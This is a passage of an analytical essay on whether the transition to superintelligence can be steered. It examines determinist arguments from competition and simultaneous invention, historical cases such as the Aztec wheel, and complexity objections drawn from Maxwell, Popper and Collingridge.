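# Whether the transition to superintelligence can be steered, and what trying is worth if it cannot

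## What "shaping the transition" means and where the doubt comes from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. The transition is the period in which people, or earlier AI systems, build superintelligence and its use spreads. Older texts call this period the singularity, a mathematical term for a point where a function has no well-defined value.

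Many researchers think that how the transition goes will matter for a very long time. One reason is the possibility of lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to change once it arises. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might all become locked in this century and then shape civilisation's path indefinitely. If so, even a modest improvement in the transition would be worth a great deal. A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that nobody can bring about that improvement.

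The transition could be slow, or it could include an intelligence explosion, which the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey defined in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014) as fast, repeated self-improvement to superintelligence. In this process, AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Whether this loop accelerates or dies away depends on the returns to research. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, progress flares up and fades. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), rapid and sustained progress requires each doubling of research effort to at least double performance, over many doublings. The paper gave AI research a roughly even chance of meeting this condition. It also estimated that achieving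 a century's worth of technological progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort over the decade, or close to one doubling a year.

Steering is deliberate action that changes the transition in the direction the actor intended. A campaigner who wants to delay superintelligence, but whose warnings prompt investors to build it sooner, has changed the transition without steering it. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, likens the world to a ship. People who row advance science and growth, which moves the ship faster towards wherever it is heading. People who anchor try to hold it in place, and people who steer anticipate particular future states of the world and act accordingly. Karnofsky favours steering but concedes that its track record looks unimpressive.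 He knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years ahead and successfully intervened in it. Much of the doubt about steering superintelligence starts from that observation.

### Six things one might try to change

People who want to shape the transition may want to affect whether anyone builds superintelligence, who builds it and when, which other technologies come before or after it, what design and values it has, or what institutions exist when it arrives. An obstacle to one of these aims need not block the others, and an argument about feasibility can easily switch from one aim to another.

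No country can prevent superintelligence from being built through its own laws if other countries are able and willing to build it. But it can still decide which safety tests its own developers must pass, and so affect the design of the systems they build. The date superintelligence arrives may be just as hard to control. Even if growth in computing power sets that date and no laboratory can shift it by more than a few weeks, people could still use the time before then to get protective technologies ready. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Karnofsky thinks few people reason this way, since most are for or against technology as a whole.

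Changing the order in which technologies are developed is difficult because a single system may serve both attack and defence. If a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as much as defenders, nobody can speed up defence alone by building it, though a government could restrict who runs it. On who builds and controls superintelligence, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making it more likely that the politicians and company heads with the most power over the technology are competent and accountable. It may be too late for some of this if a few companies already have a lead that no policy will undo. Those companies would still have to choose what values to train into their systems, and outsiders could try to influence that choice.

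The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, now sees design and values as the greatest obstacle. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods. It still calls for a rapid policy response, which would affect whether and when superintelligence arrives. Even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, other questions would remain. One, discussed in an interview with MIRI's Malo Bourgon on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is whom to trust with superintelligence.

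*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, such as agreements to share power afterwards and the reform of slow-moving institutions. Legislatures may well prove too slow to act in time, but engineers who design AI systems do not have to wait for them.

To show that nobody can steer the transition, a sceptic therefore needs either a separate argument against each of the six aims or one that covers them all. Even a good argument against a single aim is only a reason to put effort elsewhere.

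### Inherent and contingent infeasibility

Steering the transition is inherently infeasible if the nature of the process would make it fail regardless of money, skill or political will. It is contingently infeasible if more of any of these would remove or shrink the obstacle. A rough test is whether people trying to steer it would still fail with ten times the budget and the best researchers in the world.

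The test is harder to apply than it looks, as rivalry between states shows. A determinist counts rivalry as part of the process itself, since any state that holds back expects another to move ahead. A diplomat may see it as a lack of political will that negotiation could fix. Whether competition makes steering inherently infeasible depends a good deal on which of them is right, and more research funding would not settle that.

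Ignorance is easier to classify as a contingent obstacle, because people can acquire information. Dewey thought it was probably too hard to plan and enact a complete solution to the danger of an accidental catastrophe, because too little information was available. He proposed acting incrementally, so that the people who eventually face the danger know more about it, coordinate better and have more technical knowledge of safety. But people may not overcome even a contingent obstacle in time. Dewey took climate science as his model for this work, and one lesson he drew from it was that the process may take tens to hundreds of years.

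People often confuse the claim that the transition can't be steered with the claims that superintelligence is impossible or that it would be harmless. There would be no transition to steer if superintelligence were impossible, and much less reason to try if it were harmless. Someone who believes only that steering is infeasible can reject both of these other claims, and will then have a much gloomier outlook than the people who make them. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related distinction between two reasons AI might never turn on humanity. Systems of the present kind may not tend to do so, or people may have worked out how to prevent it. People would have steered the transition only in the second case, though a later observer who saw only the good outcome might find the two hard to tell apart.

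### The question MIRI asked about its own mission

The issue came up in 2013 at MIRI, which had every reason to hope for a favourable answer. Its mission, according to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), was to ensure that creating smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) On 15 June that year, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote to the researcher Jonah Sinick about a project to develop the strongest available objection to that mission. MIRI had committed in advance to publishing the emails, and they appeared in Muehlhauser and Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013).

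The prompt came from Aaronson, who had asked how anyone should act on the danger given how little anyone knew about AI. When Muehlhauser and Sinick talked to him, they found that he was doubtful because he expected AI to be several centuries away. He told them that if he gave any significant weight to its arrival within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different. Muehlhauser had already replied to that kind of doubt and wanted a harder one, so he asked how anyone could know what to do so far in advance, even granting that AI is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of the century.

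The proposition he set out for Sinick is, in paraphrase, that people today will find it very hard to improve a particular distant event through measures aimed narrowly at it. He named three ways such measures might fail.

- They might have no lasting effect. A company could adopt a strict safety rule, for example, and its next board could drop it.
- They might miss their mark, as when researchers prove theorems about a kind of AI that nobody ends up building.
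- They might backfire, which is to say make the outcome worse.

Aaronson later gave a possible example of the last kind of failure, involving MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post on Yudkowsky's book of the same name, Aaronson wrote that one can argue that Yudkowsky's warnings drew wealthy technologists' attention to the prospect of powerful AI. That attention played a direct part in the founding of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and so may have hastened what Yudkowsky feared.

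Muehlhauser reasoned that the proposition, if true, weighs against targeted interventions, which aim at one specific future event. His example was Yudkowsky's mathematical research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for humans, so the proposition would count against MIRI's own programme. It would favour broad interventions, which improve the general ability to handle whatever comes. He mentioned better decision-making institutions and the spread of rationality. In a talk on 13 July 2013, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) drew the same contrast between focusing on specific pivotal challenges and focusing on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. He defined broad interventions as relying on ripple effects whose benefits nobody can foresee, according to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*.

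Muehlhauser's proposition is much weaker than the claim that nobody can steer the transition. Anyone who accepts it can still turn to broad interventions. To rule those out too, a sceptic needs a further premise, perhaps that rivalry will override even wise institutions, or that unforeseeable effects are as likely to do harm as good.

Sinick looked into a handful of historical cases that summer, and MIRI wrote in *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) that it could not yet draw confident conclusions from them. Earlier, when Sinick introduced the project on the internet forum LessWrong in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013, posted as JonahS), one reader said he was unmoved by MIRI's case. Sinick asked whether the reader thought the risk was small or too hard to do anything about. The reader answered that he had too little confidence that anything he did would affect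 the risk in a known way. Sinick replied that this was close to his own position, but that he would change his mind if he learned of a non-negligible chance of AGI within twenty years.

### From decades ahead to a few years

In 2013 MIRI described its work as preparation for events at least a few decades away. In March 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* said there was a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade, and as of late 2026 many forecasters expect the transition within a few years. Aaronson and Sinick had each named a timescale at which he would reconsider, and those forecasts are well within both timescales.

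In *OpenAI!*, which announced in June 2022 that he would spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, Aaronson recalled his old belief that any early action would probably be useless or counterproductive. He changed his mind largely because researchers could finally test their intuitions on systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. In 2025 he still thought his earlier question had been a fair one to put to Yudkowsky in 2008, but by then he found the requests for more safety and transparency regulation and more alignment research straightforward. Nobody needed a convoluted causal chain to see how these might affect the outcome. Karnofsky defends steering on similar grounds, because he thinks the decisive events of the future are easier to foresee now than they used to be.

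A shorter horizon therefore greatly weakens the 2013 objection, which concerned distant events, but it also brings difficulties that were less pressing then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks its readers to imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. On that schedule, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think or negotiate ten times faster to match. Dewey's patient accumulation of knowledge suits a danger that is generations away, but is poorly suited to one that may be three years away. Competition has also intensified. Aaronson wrote in 2025 of AI companies "furiously racing each other" and discarding explicit commitments to safety and transparency once these got in the way. The case against steering now depends less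 on how far away superintelligence is and more on the nature of the process leading to it.

The determinist objection is that physics and competition fix the course of technology, so human choices barely alter the transition. Another objection, based on complexity, is that human choices may alter the transition a great deal, but nobody can foresee their effects well enough to push it in the direction they intend.

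## The argument that physics and competition fix the course of technology

The determinist objection draws on technological determinism, which makes the same claim about technology in general. Scholars mostly use the term to criticise one another, and few accept it for themselves. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, come close to accepting it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already fixed the future of civilisation, at least to a first approximation. They reject the image of humanity as a ship, which Karnofsky uses, and compare it instead to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

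They predict that AI agents will replace human workers entirely, and they think society is fooling itself if it hopes to stop at tools that assist people. This is not quite a prediction of superintelligence, since a system could take over every job while being only slightly better than the people it replaced. But the same reasoning applies to superintelligence, because a system far better than the best humans would give its owners an even larger advantage.

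The essay appears to contain the following argument:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, which limits the order in which people can develop them.
2. New technologies appear soon after they become possible.
3. Isolated societies that face similar problems arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and no substitute does the job nearly as well, somebody will build it.
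5. AI that replaces human labour is a technology of this kind.
6. Therefore somebody will build it.

Technologies depend on earlier ones. People could not make telescopes before they learned to grind lenses. But dependence fixes the order of two technologies only when one of them needs the other. Five technologies that share the same prerequisites and do not need each other could arrive in any of 120 orders. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He also sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them.

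Barnett and colleagues cite GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, as a recent example of how quickly invention follows opportunity. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But Nvidia's revenue depended on what customers chose to buy, and if they had bought fewer chips, the opportunity would have come later.

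The claim about overwhelming advantages allows for some apparent exceptions. Countries can restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity are close substitutes, whereas efforts to limit nuclear weapons and strong encryption were much less successful. Human cloning is another apparent exception, on this argument, because any competitive advantage from it would take many decades to appear.

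The argument that AI belongs with the irresistible technologies relies on a comparison between two ways to clean a room. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer of cleaning robots could build a thousand and clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. Since a machine could in principle do any task, the same reasoning applies to nearly every job, and a country that declined the technology would fall far behind.

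The conclusion follows from just two of the premises, those about overwhelming advantages and about AI. The other three support a much broader thesis, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order, in roughly ..." whatever anyone chooses. Drago complains that the essay begins with this broad thesis and retreats to the narrower one when it discusses nuclear power. That is a fair description, but the narrower thesis is the one that matters for superintelligence, and it could be true even if the broad one is false.

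### How competition could keep technology on one path

In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could keep people from declining an advantageous technology. He called it military–economic adaptationism. Suppose several states are free to adopt a new technology and one does. That state then produces more, or fights better, than its neighbours, which must either copy it or lose markets, territory and perhaps their independence. After enough rounds of this, every surviving state uses the technology, including those whose rulers disliked it. Firms that compete for customers are in much the same position.

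On this account, rivalry between people creates the pressure, so machines do not need a will or momentum of their own. Dafoe treats the account as a special case of a more general theory, in which different pressures select among combinations of technology and social arrangements. Another special case is constructivism, the view that social groups shape technology to suit their interests and ideas. He therefore thinks that determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions, most notably at different scales of analysis. For example, the spread of firearms looks irresistible across a continent and several centuries, even though an official's preferences might well have decided which gun a single arsenal gave its soldiers in a given year.

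The transition to superintelligence is hard to place on this scale. Its effects might be global and permanent, which suggests the determinist's wide view. But the transition may be only a few years away, and a handful of companies and governments are making most of the decisions. Competition selects among them only when firms fail or states lose wars, which may not happen many times in a few years.

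A determinist can reply that leaders foresee their own elimination and adopt the technology in advance to avoid it. This makes the mechanism much faster, but also dependent on what leaders believe about their rivals.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this dependence through the history of predictions about AI. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted that the singularity was inevitable. Ten years later he added competition to his reasons, saying that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini suspect that the prediction could be partly self-fulfilling. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

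Competition can lead a company head to build superintelligence even if she would prefer that nobody built it. Let C be her loss from building it, including the danger, and L her loss if a rival builds it and she does not. If the rival will build it with probability p, she does better to build whenever p × L is greater than C. When L is three times C, she builds once she thinks the chance is above one in three. Telling her that her rivals are certain to go ahead raises p to 1, and a reliable agreement with them could bring it close to zero.

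But if she expects to profit from superintelligence whatever her rivals do, C is negative and she builds it at any value of p. Persuading her that AGI is not inevitable would not change her decision. Fisher and Severini do not estimate how many leaders are of each kind. The numbers matter because agreements are far easier to reach among reluctant competitors than among eager ones.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a version of the inevitability argument that does not rely on competition. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Researchers may neglect a capability for a long time, but as instruments and general understanding improve, developing it becomes easier, until a tiny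 effort is enough.

The conjecture applies only if development does not cease. If a war, or a disaster during the transition itself, ended research, the conjecture would remain true and many capabilities would remain out of reach. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult even for an indefinitely long effort, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence alongside otherwise healthy science would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is therefore circular, because accepting the conjecture already means assuming that it will.

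The conjecture also sets no date. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time, in another place or not at all. He writes that the results of obtaining all these capabilities may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and culture, individual choices and chance. Having a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. His conjecture covers more technologies than the thesis about overwhelming advantages, but it leaves the path of development much more open than Barnett and colleagues would.

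### What simultaneous invention can show

The evidence that technologies appear soon after they become possible comes largely from inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could produce aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office.

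Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, mentions a 1922 list by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of nearly 150 discoveries that more than one person made independently. Such lists are meant to show that once a discovery lies close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to think of it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert K. Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of the scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death and were made again by other people. If they could do so without access to his work, Cavendish's individual genius cannot explain the discoveries.

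A list of simultaneous discoveries is weak evidence if its compilers left out discoveries made only once. Merton responded that most multiples go unrecorded because researchers abandon their work when somebody else publishes first. Kevin Kelly collects some support for this in "Convergence", a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010). In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent reported that this had happened three or more times. A study of patent disputes found that in 70 per cent of cases both sides could prove they had a working model within a year of each other. The survey is better evidence, because people are unlikely to dispute priority over a patent unless they invented the same thing at nearly the same time.

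Kelly also reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton analysed 1,546 cases and compared how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes rare chance events among many opportunities. This result fits the idea that inventors are largely interchangeable, but the same mathematics also limits how inevitable discoveries are. If each available discovery attracts μ independent discoverers on average, the share that nobody makes is e^−μ and the share that exactly one person makes is μe^−μ. With μ equal to 1, about 26 per cent of available discoveries are multiples, 37 per cent have a single discoverer, and 37 per cent go unmade during the period in question. With μ equal to 5, fewer than 1 per cent go unmade. Multiples can therefore be common while people still miss many discoveries within their reach, and how many they miss depends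 on how many people are looking.

In practice, the number of people looking for a discovery varies greatly from one discovery to another. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiple discoveries. They counted papers as the same discovery if each had independently displaced the same earlier paper, roughly meaning that later authors cited the new one instead. This test is loose, because two quite different advances could make the same older paper obsolete. The results supported Merton's main claim, that discoveries arise more from their historical context than from individual genius. They did not fit his Poisson model, because the distribution had a long tail of discoveries made many more times than the model would predict. Superintelligence very probably belongs in that tail, since many well-funded laboratories are pursuing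 it at once and the others would carry on if one closed.

These cases are good evidence that a technology would arrive without any one of its inventors. Without Hall, the world would still have had Héroult's process. But Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray were all trying to succeed, so their cases don't show what would have happened if every government had forbidden the work or all the chemists had agreed not to do it. A single engineer who resigns from an AI company on principle may well have almost no effect on whether superintelligence arrives, but a rule that binds every company could still have a large one.

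Simultaneous discovery is also weak evidence of how a discovery will be used. During the Second World War, six teams working in secret from one another discovered the four-factor formula, which nuclear scientists use to work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Three of the teams were American, one was French, one German and one Soviet. According to the physicist Spencer Weart, whose work Kelly describes, four of the teams largely ignored the formula as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those later built a bomb.

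Kelly believes that technology has a direction of its own, but he concedes that only the general concept of an invention is inevitable, not its particular form. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament shape, wire material and base design. Many more choices go into turning an idea into a widely used product. The things people most want to influence about superintelligence, such as its values and the safeguards around it, are part of its particular form.

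Even the date of an inevitable discovery can vary. Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thinks somebody else would have found relativity without Einstein, but at least ten years later. A decade makes little difference to the history of physics, but if superintelligence is a few years away, an extra decade would be several times as long as people now expect to have to prepare.

### Isolated societies and the Aztec wheel

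When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the two still had much in common. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out streets in grids around central plazas, used the concept of zero and traded with currency. Each had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but both resemble a camera.

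Any two societies can look alike if you list only what they share. But the Spanish had crossed an ocean in ships for which the Aztecs had no equivalent. Drago observes that the biological analogy has the same weakness, because species have found many ways to survive. Spiders have eight eyes, and birds can fly while humans cannot.

Kelly has more systematic evidence. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that people made independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia together with Australia). People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because textiles require thread and so have to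 follow sewing. But rock art always came before sewing, and pottery before metalwork, although neither of the later skills obviously needs the earlier one. This is the best evidence in this debate that inventions follow a more fixed order than known dependencies require.

Troeng's catalogue includes only innovations that appeared in several regions, so it cannot show how many appeared in just one. The correlation between the orders in which innovations appeared also does not depend on when they appeared, so two regions could match perfectly even if one was thousands of years behind the other.

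Drago concentrates on the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had domesticated llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs rather than to pull carts. Rough terrain cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost perfectly straight. He concludes that either societies have some choice about which technologies to pursue, or the best technology for a problem does not always appear.

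The Mesoamerican wheel fits the pattern of the wartime formula. People in Mesoamerica came up with the wheel without help from Europe, as a determinist would expect, but for centuries nobody put it to serious use. That lack of use is a good counterexample to the broad thesis that societies converge on the same solutions.

It is much weaker against the narrower thesis. Dafoe's mechanism requires rivals who use the technology, and none of the Aztecs' neighbours had carts, so nobody there lost a war or a market to a rival that did. Drago says that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. He intends this as evidence against convergence, but someone who thinks competition drives convergence would predict the same thing. AI companies and the governments behind them face plenty of competitive pressure.

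### Whether anything could refute the thesis

Drago's most serious charge is that no evidence could count against the essay's position. If a society fails to use a technology, a determinist can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. If the society adopts it centuries later, as Mexico did with wheeled vehicles, the determinist can say that adoption was always inevitable and the critic did not wait long enough. A determinist can explain any history this way, by judging a technology's advantages after seeing what happened and extending the deadline whenever necessary.

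Kelly accepts that proving conclusively that technology follows a set path would require rerunning history several times, with disturbances, to see whether the same inventions appeared in roughly the same order.

A determinist's best answer is to settle both matters in advance. Engineers and generals can often estimate what a technology would do for its users, and whether a substitute exists, before anyone has decided to adopt it. The determinist should then name a period within which at least one major competitor will have built it. Dafoe's mechanism can also be tested, because it predicts rapid adoption among close rivals and much slower or patchier adoption among sheltered societies. It would be strong evidence against the mechanism if historians found several hostile neighbours who all knew of a cheap and decisive weapon and could easily have made it, but didn't adopt it for generations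 despite having no agreement to abstain.

Barnett and colleagues partly meet this standard. They set cloning aside because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, which anybody could have known before seeing the outcome. But they do not say how many generations of restraint would change their minds. They also give no date for their central prediction, that AI agents will entirely replace human labour, so no delay could refute it.

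Adding dates and prior estimates of advantage makes the thesis defensible but much narrower. It becomes a claim about what is likely, and only for technologies with large, visible benefits in areas of intense rivalry. AI still fits that description about as well as any technology in history.

### What inevitable arrival would leave open

Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying a powerful technology or regulating its use "may be possible", though they consider giving it up altogether beyond human capabilities. Their own advice depends on this concession. They want to speed up automation because it would bring, among other things, medical cures for people alive today, but trying to speed it up would be pointless if nobody could change when it arrives.

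Drago stresses that Mechanize is recruiting engineers and benefits if they believe its goal is inevitable. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. A more important problem is that the argument, even if sound, shows only that superintelligence will arrive. A determinist still has to show that competition also fixes its timing, design, ownership and safety.

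Those who think the timing is fixed argue that progress depends on computing power and ideas that many organisations are accumulating at once, so if one laboratory pauses, the others soon reach the same point. Drago thinks the recent history of AI suggests otherwise. Google published its work on the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return promised a billion dollars to found OpenAI, and most people at the company did not expect ChatGPT to succeed when it was released. Drago thinks these choices brought general intelligence decades closer, and he notes that experts' estimates of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But estimates also shrink when a problem turns out to be easier than experts had thought. And if ideas do occur to several people at once, somebody else would probably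 have published something like the transformer before long. The choices may have brought general intelligence years closer, but there is little evidence that they brought it decades closer.

Competition appears to constrain design more strongly. An AI system that needs a person to approve each step can work no faster than that person. A company that removes the approval gets more work done for less money, and its competitors will feel obliged to follow. The pressure is the same whether the owners are idealists or cynics, so companies may be less free than they seem to choose between building an assistant and building an autonomous agent.

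Drago hopes that AI that assists people can compete with AI that automates their work. Individual customers outnumber the firms that want to automate, so developers who serve individuals may get more feedback and improve their products faster. Good AI researchers are also scarce and can refuse to work on full automation. But Drago wrote when AI agents were still unreliable, and by late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also concedes that the incentive to build assisting tools is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend. If automation takes away enough of their income first, the market for these tools will shrink.

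Competition does much less to determine who will own superintelligence. It ensures that somebody wins, but the events of a single day can decide who, as Bell and Gray found. A determinist may answer that the winner's identity hardly matters, because any company that wants to stay in front has to behave in much the same way. That is plausible while the contest lasts. But the determinist also holds that superintelligence gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. Such an owner would no longer have serious competitors, so nothing in Dafoe's mechanism would constrain what it did. The winner's values might then matter more than those of any company or government before it.

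The determinist's case is most worrying when applied to safety. Suppose two laboratories are equally capable, but one spends a fifth of its effort on safety work that doesn't improve its products. After two years it will be almost five months behind. Its customers may leave, and it will then have less money for all research, including safety research. It can accept this decline or give up its precautions. Aaronson complains that AI companies discarded explicit commitments once these became inconvenient, which is what this reasoning would lead one to expect.

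Some safety work helps a company compete, since customers will pay for a system that reliably follows their instructions. But a company is at a disadvantage if it alone takes precautions that mostly benefit people outside it, such as those against a catastrophe that would harm everyone. A government can remove this disadvantage by requiring the same precautions of every company in its market.

The determinist's best reply is that states compete too, and no authority stands above them to impose a common rule. How much this matters depends on how long a rule delays a country's laboratories and how far ahead they are. If they are a year ahead, a two-week safety test still leaves them with a lead of fifty weeks. If they are level with their rivals, the same test could let a rival finish first. An intelligence explosion would make the delay more serious, because if a year's progress took only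 a month, a laboratory two weeks behind would be behind by half a year's progress at the earlier pace. Close rivals in a very fast transition might then feel unable to run even a short test, though a developer several months ahead still could.

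## The argument that the process is too complex to steer

Somebody can reject determinism, believe that one email from a company's chief scientist might change the next thousand years, and still think that steering is hopeless. The trouble, on this view, is that nobody can tell which way the email will change them. The complexity objection has three steps:

1. The outcome of the transition depends on a great many causes that act on one another.
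2. Nobody can therefore forecast how a given action will affect the outcome.
3. Without such a forecast, nobody has a reason to expect the action to improve it.

If this argument is right, steering is inherently infeasible, because more money or skill would not make the forecast possible. The first step is hard to dispute, but the other two depend on the kind of forecast needed to steer. It may be impossible to predict the whole course of the transition, but someone who wants to improve it might only need to know what one change will do next.

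### Unstable systems and undiscovered knowledge

In *Determinism and Free Will*, an essay he delivered in Cambridge in February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system stable if a tiny difference in its present state makes only a tiny difference later. In an unstable system, a tiny difference now can make a large one within a finite time, so anyone who knows the present only approximately cannot predict the future. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest on fire and a "little word which sets the world a fighting". He called these singular points and thought more advanced beings have more of them.

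Maxwell thought people could still influence events at singular points. He wrote that all great human achievements "depend on taking advantage of these singular states when they occur". A ball on a ridge between two valleys shows how this is consistent with his claim about prediction. An observer who knows the ball's position only to within a millimetre cannot say which way it will roll, but somebody who pushes it a centimetre to the east can be confident that it will end up in the eastern valley. A small push is enough because the ball is unstable, which is also why its path is hard to predict. The push still has to be larger than the uncertainty about the ball's position, and the person has to know which way the ground slopes.

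Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Maxwell's examples and includes unforeseeable outcomes in its definition of the singularity. But it also describes a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Although nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, people can predict that the explosion will be devastating, and that is enough to see the case for disconnecting the bomb.

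The philosopher Karl Popper doubted long forecasts for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history either. This argument applies especially to superintelligence, since the transition could produce new knowledge far faster than people ever have.

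Popper ruled out unconditional prophecy of the form "Y will take place". Most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and modern society is none of these. But steering requires only conditional predictions. An engineer who has no idea who will lead the field in five years can still be right that a model will be harder to steal if the laboratory keeps it off the internet.

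Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which can change when the conditions behind them change. This distinction weakens the case of determinists who rely on the past growth of computing power. To deal with ignorance, he proposed "piecemeal social engineering", in which people pursue one specific goal at a time, look for unwanted effects and correct them. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes his description of an engineer who "knows, like Socrates, how little he knows" and carefully compares the results he expected with the results he got.

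### Collingridge's dilemma

Popper's engineer can learn from his mistakes only if he can still correct them when he notices them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge doubted that this is usually possible with technology, and he called the problem the dilemma of control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) quotes the best-known version, which begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. A longer passage in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) explains that by then the technology is often so much a part of economic and social life that controlling it is extremely difficult.

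*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that people and institutions adapt to a technology, and those who gain an interest in keeping it obstruct attempts to control it. A hospital that has replaced half its clerks with AI agents, for example, would have reason to oppose a rule that might switch the agents off.

People can steer a technology only after they know enough to control it sensibly and before it becomes too entrenched to control. Collingridge argued that this knowledge often comes after the technology is entrenched. But people can learn sooner by testing early versions, and they can delay entrenchment, as a hospital does when it keeps its paper records and a few trained clerks. Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma insurmountable, and he recommended governance that adapts to new evidence.

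*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways out. One is to keep regulation flexible enough to follow people's growing understanding of the technology, and the other is to predict, as early as possible, the different futures it might lead to. Maxwell's and Popper's arguments count heavily against prediction and much less against flexible regulation. But flexible rules are useful only if the people who write them can keep up, and in a very fast transition K and E could both fall within a few months.

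### Simple and complex cluelessness

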